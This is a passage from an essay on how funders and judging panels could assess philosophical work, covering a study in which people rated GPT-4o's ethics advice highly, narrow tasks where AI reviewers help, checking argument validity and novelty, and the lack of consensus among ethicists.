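People may not notice errors in answers they can't verify. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with answers from *The New York Times*'s ethics column, which a professional philosopher writes. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. This is evidence that the model can write good advice, or at least advice that people like, but the participants had no way to check whether the advice was right.

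AI reviewers are more useful for narrower tasks. A system can search thousands of papers for an earlier version of an argument, list objections the author missed, and point out where a word changes meaning between two premises. A person can check each finding in a few minutes. The funder could also submit an essay twice, rewording the key question the second time, and ignore the verdict if it changed.

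### What a panel can settle

Suppose a philosopher argues that a medical assistant in a certain country should tell families the diagnosis first, because it should do what patients want and most patients there want this. A judge can see that the conclusion doesn't follow, because some patients there don't. The philosopher could repair the argument by adding a premise that the assistant may treat patients alike when it can't ask them. Judges who disagree about that premise could still agree that the argument is now valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. With enough effort, someone could check the argument's validity in Lean.

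Judges can also check whether the argument is new, though they may need to know several literatures, as Saad found in the AI Impacts contest. They can check the paper against a list of known objections to see which ones it answers. They will agree less often about whether an answer succeeds, but they can usually tell whether it addresses the objection. After a few years they can see who has used the work, and whether hospitals and developers found it covered the cases they met.

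None of this settles whether the conclusion is right. A valid argument shows only that nobody can consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. A reader who is sure that families should not hear first can take the argument as a reason to reject a premise. Professional philosophers have not converged on which premises to keep. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 37% of those who answered favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. (They could choose more than one.)

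A funder can therefore reward a philosopher for showing exactly what a person must give up to reject a conclusion, and judges from all three camps could recognize when this was done well. But these qualities are only the measurable part of the job. If the funder paid $1,000 for each objection answered, it would receive papers that answered many weak objections and avoided the most important one.
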